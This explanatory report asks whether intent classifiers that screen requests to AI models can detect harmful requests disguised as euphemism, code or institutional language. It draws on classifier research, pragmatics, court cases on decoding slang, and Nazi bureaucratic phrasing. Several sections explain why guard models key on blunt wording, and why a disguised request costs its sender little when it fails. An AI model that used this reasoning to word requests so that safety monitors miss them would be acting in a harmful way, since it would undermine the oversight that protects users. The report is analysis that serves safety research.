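# Can Intent Classifiers Catch Harmful Requests Phrased in Euphemism and Institutional Code?

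## What is coded language, and what does an intent classifier do?

Coded language is wording that lets a speaker convey something without naming it. Most of it is harmless: managers "let people go", parents phrase things so that a child won't understand, and armies give projects uninformative names. Coded language becomes a safety problem when someone plans harm and words the plan so that a listener who would object does not notice.

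AI systems now face a version of this problem. Many companies place a program called an intent classifier between the user and the AI model to catch requests that the model should not answer. The classifier reads each request and labels it harmful or harmless, but it can only infer the sender's purpose from the text. A harmful request in mild words is therefore a hard test of whether the classifier has learned to recognise the act or only the words people usually use for it.

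### Four kinds of code and two tests

A euphemism is a milder or vaguer substitute for a plain expression. A code word is an ordinary or invented word that a group has given a private meaning. A dog whistle has a second, often hateful meaning for part of its audience but sounds innocent to the rest. Institutional code is administrative, legal, technical or managerial language that describes a harmful act as routine work.

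Two tests help separate them. The key test is whether a reader needs private knowledge, held only by insiders, to recover the meaning. The description test is whether the words are also a true, if vague, description of what they stand for.

| Kind | Historical example | Private key needed? | True but vague description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | "the Troubles", for decades of violence in Northern Ireland | No | Yes |
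| Code word | "tank", for a secret armoured vehicle in 1915 | Yes | No |
| Dog whistle | "wonder-working power", in a presidential speech of 2003 | Yes, for the second meaning | No, the words make a separate and innocent statement |
| Institutional code | "regime change", for the overthrow of a foreign government | No | Yes |

The meanings of euphemisms are public knowledge. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, give the example of "let go" for "fired", which any fluent speaker of English understands. A learner may not know "the birds and the bees", for which they found no Turkish counterpart, but can look it up, and nobody is trying to hide its meaning. The harder problem for software is that the same words are often used literally. "Disabled" is a euphemism when it describes a veteran but not when it describes a firewall. The English collection that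 Biyik and colleagues draw on holds 1,841 euphemistic uses of such terms and 1,257 literal ones, so a program that treated every occurrence as a euphemism would be wrong about two times in five.

"Tank" began as a code word, and an outsider who took it in its ordinary sense would have believed something false. Britain's National Army Museum says the developers of the armoured vehicle first called it a "Land Cruiser" or "Land Destroyer", worried that the name would give the weapon away, and settled on "tank" on Christmas Eve 1915. The Australian War Memorial notes some debate about the origin and traces the word to "water carrier", an innocent name meant to divert the enemy's attention. The meaning did not stay secret for long. The vehicles went into battle in September 1916, and "tank" became their ordinary name.

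Computer scientists often use "euphemism" to mean what this report calls a code word. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) defines euphemisms as "ordinary-sounding words with a secret meaning" and gives the examples "pot" (a container or marijuana) and "heater" (an appliance or a firearm). A program's success at finding euphemisms in this sense, such as drug slang, therefore doesn't show that it can interpret tactful or official phrasing.

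A dog whistle also needs a key, but it has to work for two audiences at once. Saul's *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) gives an example from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, which spoke of "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political uplift, while fundamentalist Christians recognized a phrase that refers to the power of Christ. Even they could take it in two ways, as an explicitly Christian claim or merely as a sign that the president spoke their language. Saul reports that some Christians who heard her present the example thought the explicit reading would be heretical. So knowing the key narrows the meaning but doesn't always settle it. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) adds that dog whistles are politically useful because a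 speaker who is challenged can claim to have intended only the literal meaning.

Institutional code gives the same results as euphemism on both tests, and the distinction between the two isn't sharp. Biyik and colleagues count "regime change" among their English euphemisms. Institutional code differs in its register and in how it presents the act. "The Troubles" softens a painful subject for everyone who has to talk about it. "Regime change", as American officials used it of Iraq before the 2003 invasion, is accurate but doesn't mention war, so a war against a government sounds something like an administrative transition.

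*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded expressions by how a reader recovers the hidden meaning. This distinction probably matters most for a classifier, because it determines what kind of knowledge the program lacks. When a group gives an existing sign a new meaning, the reader must have learned that meaning, but when a writer talks around a subject, the reader infers it from the utterance, the context and shared background knowledge. Developers can supply a missing association by adding it to a glossary, at least until the group changes the word. A glossary does not help with institutional code, because each word already has its dictionary meaning and the program has to work out what act the description refers to.

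### What is said and what is meant

The standard account of that kind of inference comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), one person asks another how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With that last remark, the speaker says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but might mean that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice introduced the verb "implicate" for meaning one thing by saying another, and the noun "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way.

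Grice explains how the hearer gets from one to the other. Conversation is normally cooperative, so speakers expect each other to give enough information and not too much, to say what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, but the hearer has no reason to think that the speaker has stopped cooperating. The hearer therefore looks for a thought that would make the remark relevant, and concludes that the speaker thinks the friend may be dishonest. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out and does nothing to prevent it, so this is what the speaker meant.

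According to Grice, the inference depends on the conventional meaning of the words, what they refer to, the expectation of cooperation, the context, and other background knowledge. He adds the more demanding condition that both parties have all of this available and know or assume that they do. A program that receives a single request has the words and may have plenty of general knowledge from its training, but it has very little of the background that this sender shares with particular people.

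The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a simpler example of how much context contributes to meaning. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." She means that she is not going. If Alan had asked what she was going to do that day, the same words would have meant that she was going to work, so her sentence alone is not enough to tell which she means.

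Implicatures are also easy to withdraw. Barb could add that she might be able to leave early, which would cancel the refusal without contradicting what she said. This is presumably why the dog whistler can deny the message. Grice also points out that several explanations may fit a remark equally well, which leaves the implicature indeterminate, so a reader who decodes a message has at best found its most likely explanation.

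Grice discusses a situation close to the problem of screening requests. Two adults are talking in front of a child, and one is deliberately obscure, though not too obscure, in the hope that the other adult will understand and the child will not. An intent classifier is roughly in the child's position, since the sender wants the AI model to understand the request and the classifier to miss it. The sender has an advantage over the first adult, because the model doesn't have to understand the whole message as the second adult does. It only has to understand the task, and it can give a useful answer without recognising that the task is harmful.

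Grice's account fits best where a speaker wants at least one hearer to work out the hidden meaning. Institutional code often has no such hearer. An official who writes "regime change" in a memorandum is not hinting at anything. Grice allows for speakers who quietly break a conversational rule and so are liable to mislead, and an official who describes the policy but leaves out the war might be breaking one by giving less information than the reader needs. But then the reader has no implicature to recover, only an omission to notice. Saul makes a related complaint about what she calls covert dog whistles, which influence an audience only as long as the audience does not notice them. She argues that theories of consciously conveyed content miss these altogether.

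### How an intent classifier works

Developers of an intent classifier start with a large set of requests that people or other AI models have labelled harmful or harmless. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) quotes examples from the training data of WildGuard, a widely used classifier. The question "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" is labelled safe, while an instruction to write a blog post that publicly shames a teenager is labelled harmful.

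The program turns each request into numbers and combines them, using many adjustable weights, into a score for how harmful the request looks. Training compares the score with the request's label and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, repeating this across the whole set of examples. The classifier learns whatever pattern in the examples reproduces the labels, without anyone writing a rule for what counts as harm.

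To turn a classifier's score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the program flags a request. Tasawong and colleagues use the common default of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, instead runs each classifier on 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of them. This gives every classifier the same false-alarm rate on these prompts, which makes the comparison between them fair.

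Two intent classifier designs come up throughout the research, guard models and activation probes. A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to classify the intent of requests before they reach another model. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request, rather than the request's text.

Four measures describe how well each of these programs performs. To see how they differ, suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful.

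| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, which in this example is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, 9 of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 80 of 89, or about 90%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. If the base rate falls, precision falls too, even if the classifier stays the same.

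Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and other ways of making a classifier stricter tend to have the same effect. The guard model Aegis, for example, comes in a permissive and a defensive version. Across six benchmarks, Tasawong and colleagues measured an average recall of 79.8% and precision of 70.7% for the permissive version, and a recall of 90.1% and precision of 61.3% for the defensive one. Which version is better depends on whether missing a harmful request is worse than blocking a harmless one.

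Recall can hide a classifier's failure on coded language because it is an average over whatever harmful requests the testers collected. If 80 of the 100 harmful requests in the table were blunt and the 20 that got through were all disguised, recall would still be 80%, even though the classifier missed every disguised request.

### Explicitness, harm and purpose

Discussions of harmful requests tend to run together three properties that can vary independently.

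Karne defines explicitness as how directly the wording states its aim, and stresses that it does not depend on what the sender is requesting. His example of alarming words with a harmless aim is "how do I kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A request can also be inexplicit and harmful, if it leaves the reader to infer a dangerous aim.

Rewording a request does not change how harmful the requested act is, because that depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. For example, a chemical is just as toxic when the request uses its trade name.

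The wording of a request may not reveal the sender's purpose. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can use the same words to ask about the same act, such as opening a door without its key. A historian or novelist may also describe an atrocity in the bluntest language and intend no harm.

A reader can tell how explicit a text is from the text alone. The text also gives decent evidence of the act being requested, if the reader knows enough about the world, but often very little evidence of the purpose. The word "intent" blurs the distinction between act and purpose, both in the research and in the name "intent classifier." Karne rewrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness while holding "intent" fixed, and used both AI judges and human annotators to check that he had. They could confirm that the three versions ask for the same thing, but not why anybody would send them,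 which he did not need to know for his experiment. Firoozfar and colleagues are stricter and deliberately leave communicative intent out of their classification of coded expressions.

The labels in a training set have the same limit, because they record somebody's judgement of a text. An intent classifier can therefore realistically aim to judge the act and sometimes guess at the purpose. But it may fail even to judge the act, and may instead learn to detect explicit wording.

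The reason is that training corrects the program only when its scores disagree with the labels. If nearly every harmful request in the training set names the harm outright, and almost no harmless request uses such blunt wording, a rule that flags blunt wording fits the labels about as well as one that flags requests for harmful acts. Nothing in training then favours the rule the developers had in mind.

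Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes how a model that has found a predictive feature may come to base its decisions entirely on that feature, even if it is only an accident of the dataset.

There is also some reason to expect a classifier to learn the wrong rule, since spotting a word is easier than understanding a request. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies this idea to the training that teaches reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability" appear often in safety data, although they do not determine whether a prompt is harmful. Training picks up such simple cues first, and once they have removed most of the error, little is left to push the model towards the more complicated relationships that do determine harm. The paper offers this explanation as an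 intuition, and it concerns models that refuse, not separate classifiers. Still, the argument requires only an easy cue and a labelled dataset, so it should apply to intent classifiers too.

Tasawong and colleagues checked whether the cues are really there in WildGuard's training data. For each word w and label y they computed a quantity called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

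The term p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together. The ratio compares how likely the label is when the word is present with how likely it is overall. If the word makes no difference, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the word scores 0. Words score high when they are common and make the label much more likely, and these are the words that could be most useful to a classifier.

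The five entries most closely tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while "Write", "Create" and "Generate" leaned towards harmful. These words have nothing to do with harm, but the harmless examples in the set are mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly instructions. Words associated with the harmful label made up about 34% of an average harmful example and 17% of an average safe one. A lexical cue, a word or phrase that by itself makes a text look harmful, can therefore arise solely from how the examples were written. A classifier is even more likely to rely on blunt vocabulary, because such vocabulary often does accompany harm outside the training set.

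An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If the test requests come from the same source as the training requests, blunt wording and harm go together in both sets, so a classifier that has learned to detect only blunt wording will still score well. Detecting blunt wording and detecting harm give different answers on harmless requests that sound violent and on harmful ones that sound dull. Results on Karne's rewritten requests, which vary the wording but keep the act the same, indicate that current classifiers rely considerably on explicit wording.

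## How do courts and linguists establish what a coded message meant?

Courts had to interpret innocent-sounding messages long before AI companies did, and they have usually had much more evidence than the words themselves. In July 2001 a man named Pinillos told an associate, Rafa, that he had a customer for 100 kilos of cocaine, though the two spoke only of "laptops" and "computers". Rafa was in contact with an agent of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, and he later testified that the words were code in case law enforcement overheard them.

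Someone who used a code is the best witness to what it meant. Without one, investigators and linguists have to infer the meaning from how people used the words and what happened afterwards.

### From an odd phrase to a tested reading

The analyst starts by collecting as many uses of the suspicious term as possible, preferably by the same people. A single use is weak evidence, because almost any noun can stand for a drug in one sentence. If "computers" means cocaine, that reading must also make sense in the other calls where the word appears, so each additional call tests it.

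The next step is to look for uses that make no sense literally. At a going rate of about $13,500 a kilo, Pinillos's customer needed about $1.4 million, and nobody pays that for 100 laptops. A mismatch like this suggests that the literal reading is wrong, but it doesn't show which reading is right.

The analyst then compares the term with known usage in the group. *Duppying Yoots in a Dog Eat Dog World, kmt* (2017), by Tim Grant, a forensic linguist at Aston University, describes such casework. "Duppy" is a Jamaican word for a ghost, and as a verb in street slang it can mean to kill. Ordinary dictionaries are little help with such words, so a linguist has to turn to slang dictionaries, song lyrics and online posts by people who talk the same way. Even these give only a range of senses. People use violent slang loosely, and a court needs to know whether the writer was planning a killing, threatening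 a beating or just boasting.

Last, the analyst checks the reading against events outside the text, such as payments, seizures and meetings. This step does the most to separate a correct reading from a merely ingenious one, because the first three steps draw on language alone, and a clever reader can usually make the words fit a wrong reading. If a message about computers on Friday is really about cocaine, somebody should turn up on Friday with cocaine or the money for it.

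Some codes can't be interpreted by comparing them with known usage. *Forensic linguistic examination in criminal cases involving illegal drug sales* (2025), a Russian study of criminal case files and online drug advertisements, describes gangs that mix slang with "one-time codes", stylistically neutral words that the participants have given a special meaning. If that meaning lasts for only one deal, there is no wider usage to consult and perhaps only a handful of messages. Software that learns drug slang from large numbers of posts has the same difficulty. The study recommends contextual analysis, which examines a word against the surrounding text and the non-verbal setting, including what the participants took for granted. The non-verbal setting may provide nearly all the evidence of what a one-time code meant.

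The linguists Morton, Chiang and Coulthard write in *Forensic Linguistics in the United Kingdom* that linguistic evidence has helped investigators and formed part of wider cases in court, but that a British case is unlikely to succeed or fail on it alone.

### What an officer may tell a jury

Tiersma and Solan (2002), in *The Linguist on the Witness Stand*, found more than a hundred published court opinions that mention language experts. American judges readily admitted testimony on foreign languages, technical terms and jargon, but they were often reluctant to let an expert explain a text in ordinary standard English, partly because they thought a jury could interpret it just as well. Coded language is hard to classify because it can use ordinary words as jargon. A judge has to accept that "computers", for example, might be jargon before an expert can explain it.

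In drug cases the expert is often a police officer or federal agent. *United States v. Campbell*, a 2021 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, is a typical example. Police in South Carolina stopped Marion Campbell's car over a broken headlight and found methamphetamine, a loaded handgun and small empty bags. In recorded calls from jail, Campbell and his ex-girlfriend discussed the price and quality of something called "clear". When he told her which kind of ammonia to buy, she reminded him not to say such things on that phone, and he said the ammonia was for their "cleaning business".

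Todd Briggs, a retired DEA agent, explained the calls to the jury. He had interviewed more than a hundred traffickers and listened to hundreds of hours of surveillance, but his only part in this investigation was listening to the calls. The defence objected to any testimony from him about Campbell's intent. The prosecution replied that he would cover only what the coded language meant and how the drug trade works. The judge admitted him on that basis and warned him not to suggest that he knew what Campbell intended.

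Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) draws the same line. In a criminal trial, it forbids an expert to give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. The rule suits a case like Campbell's because Briggs could learn from years of listening to traffickers what "clear" usually means to them, but not what Campbell planned to do with the bag in his car door. The jury had to decide that, and it could use the decoded calls as evidence. The trial judge had admitted one of them specifically to prove intent to distribute.

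In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an agent to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because an opinion about most couriers is not an opinion about the defendant. The distinction is thin, since jurors can easily infer from such testimony that the defendant knew too.

Campbell appealed, arguing in part that Briggs had never explained his method of decoding. Two of the three judges assumed for the sake of argument that this was an error but held that it was harmless, since the contents of the car were enough to convict. They added that the Fourth Circuit had never required an agent to tie each interpretation to a specific experience. Judge Wynn agreed with the result but thought admitting the testimony was a mistake, because Briggs had offered virtually no explanation of how he decoded words such as "clear", "shake" and "crumble". Under cross-examination,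 Briggs had agreed that "shake" could also refer to marijuana.

Wynn's argument seems stronger. Tiersma and Solan list a method's known rate of error among the considerations the Supreme Court has given judges for assessing scientific testimony, and the Court later extended its general approach to experts who rely on experience. But an experienced expert's error rate can be known only if someone checks the expert's interpretations against the truth, and nothing in the Campbell opinion suggests that anyone had done this for Briggs.

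Wynn also doubts the usual assumption that drug dealers use code to hide what they are doing. He suspects that much of this code is precise shop talk among people for whom a misunderstanding can be more dangerous than an arrest. If so, a special vocabulary is better evidence that speakers belong to a trade than that they want to deceive.

The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been stricter about how far an officer's interpretation may go. In *United States v. Mejia* (2008), Judge Hall describes an earlier case, *United States v. Dukagjini* (2003), in which prosecutors called the DEA agent who had worked on the investigation to interpret recorded conversations. The trial judge told the prosecutors to limit his testimony to "words of the trade, jargon" and the general practices of dealers. The agent explained terms such as "dry" and "cooked", but he also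 used his knowledge of the case to explain what specific exchanges meant.

The appeals court found that he had strayed outside his expertise but let the convictions stand. As Hall recounts, the court said an officer can exceed his or her expertise either by interpreting conversations in general instead of code words, or by giving an ambiguous slang term a meaning picked up from working on the case, when the term has no fixed meaning among drug dealers or within the particular conspiracy. In *United States v. Londono-Tabarez* the same court repeated that such witnesses may not interpret statements that are "patently not drug code".

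The second limit guards against counting the same evidence twice. An investigator who already believes the defendant is guilty will tend to read an ambiguous word as incriminating. If the jury then treats his interpretation as separate evidence, his belief that the defendant is guilty becomes evidence of guilt. Events outside the text can still help show what a word meant, but the jury should hear about them from witnesses and documents and make the connection itself.

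In Mejia, a trial of MS-13 members charged over two drive-by shootings on Long Island, police investigator Hector Alicea testified as an expert on the gang. He almost completely ignored the division between explaining how a gang works and supplying facts about its crimes. Judge Hall accepted that officers may explain a gang's jargon, membership rules and hierarchy. But Alicea also told the jury that MS-13 had committed between 18 and 23 murders on Long Island since June 2000, and he had taken his information about its links to Mexican drug cartels from the internet. The court vacated the convictions and ordered a new trial. Hall suggested that an expert could properly explain how graffiti near a body pointed to the gang, once other evidence had established the murder.

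Courts still vary in what testimony they allow from investigators. In one ruling, published by the legal reporting service Leagle, the court let a detective from the investigation interpret "otherwise innocuous terms" in a recording that was the main evidence of a drug sale. In *United States v. Cruz*, the judges held that the trial court should have excluded a DEA agent's expert testimony and that, even with it, the evidence was too weak to convict the defendant of a heroin offence.

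### Why people hint at bribes and threats

The laptop code was meant to hide a conversation from outsiders. Someone offering a bribe has a different problem, because the person who might object is the listener. Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee analysed this problem in *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (2008). Their main example is a driver stopped for a traffic offence who wants to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt.

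| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Offers no bribe | Traffic ticket | Traffic ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free for the price of the bribe | Arrest for bribery |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free for the price of the bribe | Traffic ticket |

The hint gives the driver the best available outcome with either kind of officer. A corrupt officer recognises the offer and takes it. An honest officer may recognise it too but can't prove it, so the driver gets only the ticket.

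To put this in symbols, let p be the driver's estimate of the chance that the officer is corrupt, and let the bribe cost b, the ticket t and an arrest a, where b is the smallest and a the largest. The expected costs are:

No bribe: t

Open bribe: pb + (1 − p)a

Hint: pb + (1 − p)t

Hinting at a bribe costs the driver less on average than staying silent if there is any chance that the officer is corrupt, and less than offering one openly if there is any chance that he is honest. Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest the equivalent of $5,000. If the officer is equally likely to be corrupt or honest, silence costs $200, an open bribe averages $2,525 and a hint averages $125. An open bribe would cost less than silence only if the driver were more than about 97% sure that the officer was corrupt.

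The table leaves out the chance that a corrupt officer misses the hint or that an honest one can act on it. A vaguer hint is safer but easier to miss, so the best wording is clear enough for a corrupt officer to understand but too vague for an honest one to make an arrest. Hinting is worthwhile because recognizing an offer takes less evidence than making an arrest. A hint can be deniable in this sense even if nobody believes the denial, since the officer may be certain that he heard an offer and still have too little evidence to take to court.

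The same reasoning applies to veiled threats. When an extortionist tells a shop owner it would be a shame if something happened to the shop, the owner understands the demand, but the police have only a comment about bad luck as evidence. Pinker and his colleagues extend the reasoning to sexual and social solicitations, where a rebuff brings embarrassment or a damaged relationship instead of arrest. A hint also lets both sides avoid acknowledging what each of them knows.

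A court has to interpret a hint from the circumstances, because the speakers never agreed on a key to its meaning. In an example that Pinker and his colleagues take from the film *Fargo*, a driver shows a policeman his wallet with a banknote sticking out and suggests settling the matter on the spot. The banknote makes it much clearer than his words do that he is offering a bribe.

Someone who sends a disguised request to an AI system faces similar risks and rewards, but the worst outcome is often milder. If the system refuses suspicious requests but takes no further action, a sender whose hint fails loses little more than the time it takes to write another.

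### Abid Naseer's wedding

In the case of Abid Naseer, a Pakistani student in Manchester, British and American authorities examined the same messages under different standards of proof. On 3 April 2009 Naseer emailed a contact in Peshawar whom he called "Sohaib". *A Terrorist Conspiracy Via Email*, Just Security's account of his American trial, quotes the message: "My affair with Nadia is soon turning to family life." Naseer wrote that both families had agreed to hold the nikah, or Islamic wedding, between the 15th and the 20th of the month, and that Sohaib should be ready. Earlier emails had discussed several other women and Naseer's plan to buy a reliable vehicle for his bride.

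Police arrested Naseer and several other men on 8 April, then released them without charge on 21 April. The government tried to deport him and four others as threats to national security, and they appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears such cases partly in secret. The commission refused them bail while they waited, for reasons set out in *'XC' and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Mitting, 2009). In open court, the government's case centred on seven emails. MI5 thought that the women's names "could be" ingredients for a bomb and that the wedding was "most likely" an attack. Naseer's barrister called this far-fetched and argued that the emails would look like innocent social talk once his side had examined everything else on the computer.

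The bail ruling established little about what the emails meant, because the commission asked only whether the Security Service was clearly wrong and found that this had not been shown. Mitting acknowledged that the police had found no explosives and called this "at least a significant gap" in the government's case.

In its full ruling on 18 May 2010, the commission went further, saying it was "satisfied that Naseer was an al-Qaeda operative", as BBC News reported in *'Al-Qaeda ringleader' wins appeal against deportation* (2010). It rejected his story about looking for a wife as "utterly implausible", according to The Independent. But it also recognised a "complete absence of any evidence of the handling or preparation of explosives", as quoted by openDemocracy. Naseer still won his appeal because he risked torture in Pakistan.

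The commission had heard much of the evidence in secret, so its reasoning is hard for outsiders to assess. Its treatment of another student, Shoaib Khan, is a reason for caution about the 2009 stage. The government had claimed that the four other men attended one or both of two meetings where, in the Security Service's assessment, the group discussed the "nikah". In 2009 the commission did not find this claim clearly wrong, but in 2010 it found no evidence of wrongdoing by Khan.

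British prosecutors never charged Naseer. The United States had him extradited and tried him in Brooklyn in 2015, where he represented himself and insisted the emails contained no code. The jury heard a lot of evidence that did not depend on the wording of his messages.

The most important evidence concerned Sohaib, who had used the same email account to direct Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. Zazi testified that Sohaib told him to use "marriage" as code for the attack. In September 2009, just before driving to New York, Zazi emailed Sohaib that "the marriage is ready", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Al-Qaeda Operative Convicted For Role In International Terrorism Plot*. Zazi had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecution, so he had an incentive to be helpful, but he sent the email before he had any deal to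 protect. Sohaib had received wedding messages from two men who had never met, Zazi and Naseer, and Zazi was certainly planning a bombing.

Prosecutors also tested the innocent explanation. Just Security reports that MI5 officers watched Naseer closely for weeks and never saw him with a woman. A former girlfriend testified that she had intended to marry him but he called off the wedding in late March, days before he announced one to Sohaib.

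A third piece of evidence, a letter written with no trial in mind, came from the compound in Pakistan where American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Al-Qaeda's head of external operations wrote it to bin Laden eight days after the Manchester arrests, and the U.S. Attorney's Office says it discussed the arrests of Naseer and his associates.

Other evidence was weaker. Naseer had stored 61 photographs of a Manchester shopping centre and its surroundings in his drafts folder, where prosecutors said his handler could open them without either man sending an email. The pictures were suggestive, but people also photograph their friends outside shops. He had also downloaded anthems about "death in large numbers", which indicate sympathy with violence more than a plan. The police still had no bomb, bomb ingredients or car. They had brought the arrests forward after a senior officer accidentally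 exposed the operation to photographers, so the absence of explosives could mean there was no plot or that they had interrupted one early.

Reading the wedding as an attack deserves more confidence than matching each woman to an ingredient, because independent evidence supported it. The matching rested much more on the prosecutor's argument that Naseer's descriptions of the women suited the chemicals, and a determined reader could probably find other substances that fit. The Security Service's wording, "most likely" for the wedding and "could be" for the names, seems about right. The jury didn't need to settle every name to convict.

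The jury found Naseer guilty on all three counts, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years. In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Naseer*, calling the evidence "overwhelming". It added that some of the disputed background testimony had been "critical to understanding" the coded messages. In 2022 the trial judge threw out the conviction for conspiring to use a destructive device because the Supreme Court had struck down, as too vague, part of the legal definition of a "crime of violence" on which that count relied. That reason was unrelated to the emails. The judge cut the sentence to 30 years, and the Second Circuit affirmed the decision in *Naseer v. United States* (2025).

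### Finding a code that isn't there

A decoder can also hear a hidden meaning that the speaker never intended. Roger Shuy is the linguist who did most to bring this problem before American courts. By 1993 he had consulted in more than two hundred cases and testified in about thirty-five, according to Tiersma and Solan.

One of Shuy's best-known analyses concerns John DeLorean, the founder of a failing car company. Federal agents arrested him in October 1982 after secretly recording him in a cocaine sting. The word "investment" came up repeatedly in the recordings. DeLorean was desperate for people to invest in his company, while the informant and the undercover agents were steering him towards investing in a drug deal. Much of the talk fitted either meaning, so each side could come away with a different idea of what they had discussed. A juror who already knew that the case was about cocaine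 would naturally assume they were discussing the drug deal.

Shuy analyzed recordings by tracking who raised each topic and how the other person responded. An "uh-huh" may signal agreement, or only that someone is listening. If an agent brings up drugs and the suspect changes the subject, the recording contains talk about drugs, but the suspect may not have done any of it. Shuy worried that jurors who hear such a tape attribute the whole conversation to everyone in it.

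His analysis doesn't explain all the evidence in the case. At the last meeting, agents showed DeLorean a suitcase of cocaine and he called it "better than gold", which is hard to reconcile with a misunderstanding about car finance. The jury acquitted him in August 1984, but his lawyers had also argued entrapment, so the verdict doesn't show that the jurors accepted the innocent reading of "investment". The analysis does show how an ambiguous word can look like code once listeners know what the speaker is accused of.

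In the "Pizzagate" affair of 2016, people found a code where none existed. WikiLeaks had published tens of thousands of stolen emails belonging to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Readers on internet forums decided that "pizza", "cheese" and "pasta" were code words for child abuse, and that the abusers operated from the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. On 4 December Edgar Maddison Welch, who believed this, entered the restaurant with a rifle to free the children. He fired several shots, found no children and no basement, and surrendered. Nobody was hurt, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

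The forum readers had followed parts of the forensic method. They collected many uses of the words and looked for ones that seemed strange, such as a message about a handkerchief with a "pizza-related" map on it. The great majority of the food emails made sense as emails about food, and a large archive will contain some strange messages even if nobody is using a code. If an outsider would find one ordinary email in a thousand baffling, an archive of 50,000 has about 50 that a reader looking for a code could mistake for evidence.

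Their comparison with known usage was wrong in a subtler way. Some anonymous message boards did use a food term as slang for images of child abuse. The readers knew this slang from their own online communities and applied it to political staff in Washington, without evidence that the staff used it. Zazi's "marriage", by contrast, came from the man who was receiving Naseer's emails.

The readers also never tested their theory in a way that could have refuted it. They had found no victim, witness or payment, and they took this lack of evidence as a sign that the conspirators had hidden it well. Welch was the first to make the obvious check, and he found within minutes that the theory was false.

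### What a single message leaves out

Someone who saw only Naseer's email of 3 April 2009, without knowing who sent or received it, would reasonably have concluded that a man was getting married. Far more people write about weddings than plan bombings in the language of weddings, so a rule strict enough to catch this message would also flag a great many real invitations. An expert linguist with only the text could not have done much better, because "Nadia", "nikah" and "family life" are ordinary words in an email about a wedding.

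The investigators succeeded because they could draw on evidence from outside the messages. They knew who Sohaib was and who else wrote to him. They could watch Naseer, search his computer, question a former girlfriend and call a witness who had used the same code. They also had years to gather evidence. The letter from bin Laden's compound surfaced two years after the arrests, and the trial took place four years after that. Naseer could offer his own explanation, which gave the prosecution specific claims to check, and in most trials a defence lawyer has good reason to look for an innocent reading that investigators missed. An intent classifier that screens one request before the model answers lacks this outside evidence, the time to gather it, and anyone to offer or argue for another reading.

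Naseer's message could leave out the plan because Sohaib already knew it and needed only a date. Someone writing to an AI model has no prior agreement with it, so to get useful help they have to describe the task well enough for the model to carry it out. Their request will therefore often contain more evidence about the act than a message between conspirators would, which helps the classifier.

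## How does official language make harmful acts sound routine?

Naseer could rely on a private code because only one man had to understand him. Clerks, drivers, accountants and guards all have to act on an institution's paperwork, and nobody can expect a code taught to thousands of employees to stay secret. Officials who organised harm on this scale often described it in words their staff already used for ordinary work. Readers of such documents don't need a key, but they have to notice what the description leaves out.

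### Four habits of office prose

Two of the examples below, "pacification" and "rendition", appear in *Tortured Language* (Mariner, 2009), a commentary on American interrogation policy. The other two come from Nazi documents of 1942: the minutes of a conference, and a memorandum about vans in which the SS gassed people.

| Device | What people did | Official wording |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract noun in place of an action | Air forces bombed villages | "pacification" |
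| Passive verb with no agent | The SS would kill any Jews who survived forced labour | survivors to be "treated accordingly" |
| People counted as units | The SS gassed 97,000 people in three vans | 97,000 "processed" |
| Harmful step named by its administrative function | Agents kidnapped a suspect and took him to another country | "rendition" |

An abstract noun such as "pacification" turns a series of acts into a thing, so the writer no longer has to say who did what to whom. A passive verb keeps the action but lets the writer leave out the person responsible. The memorandum about the vans also omits the word for the victims. It gives the number 97,000 with no noun after it, and the reader has to supply "people". "Rendition", a legal term for handing over a prisoner, describes a real step in the procedure but leaves out the kidnapping.

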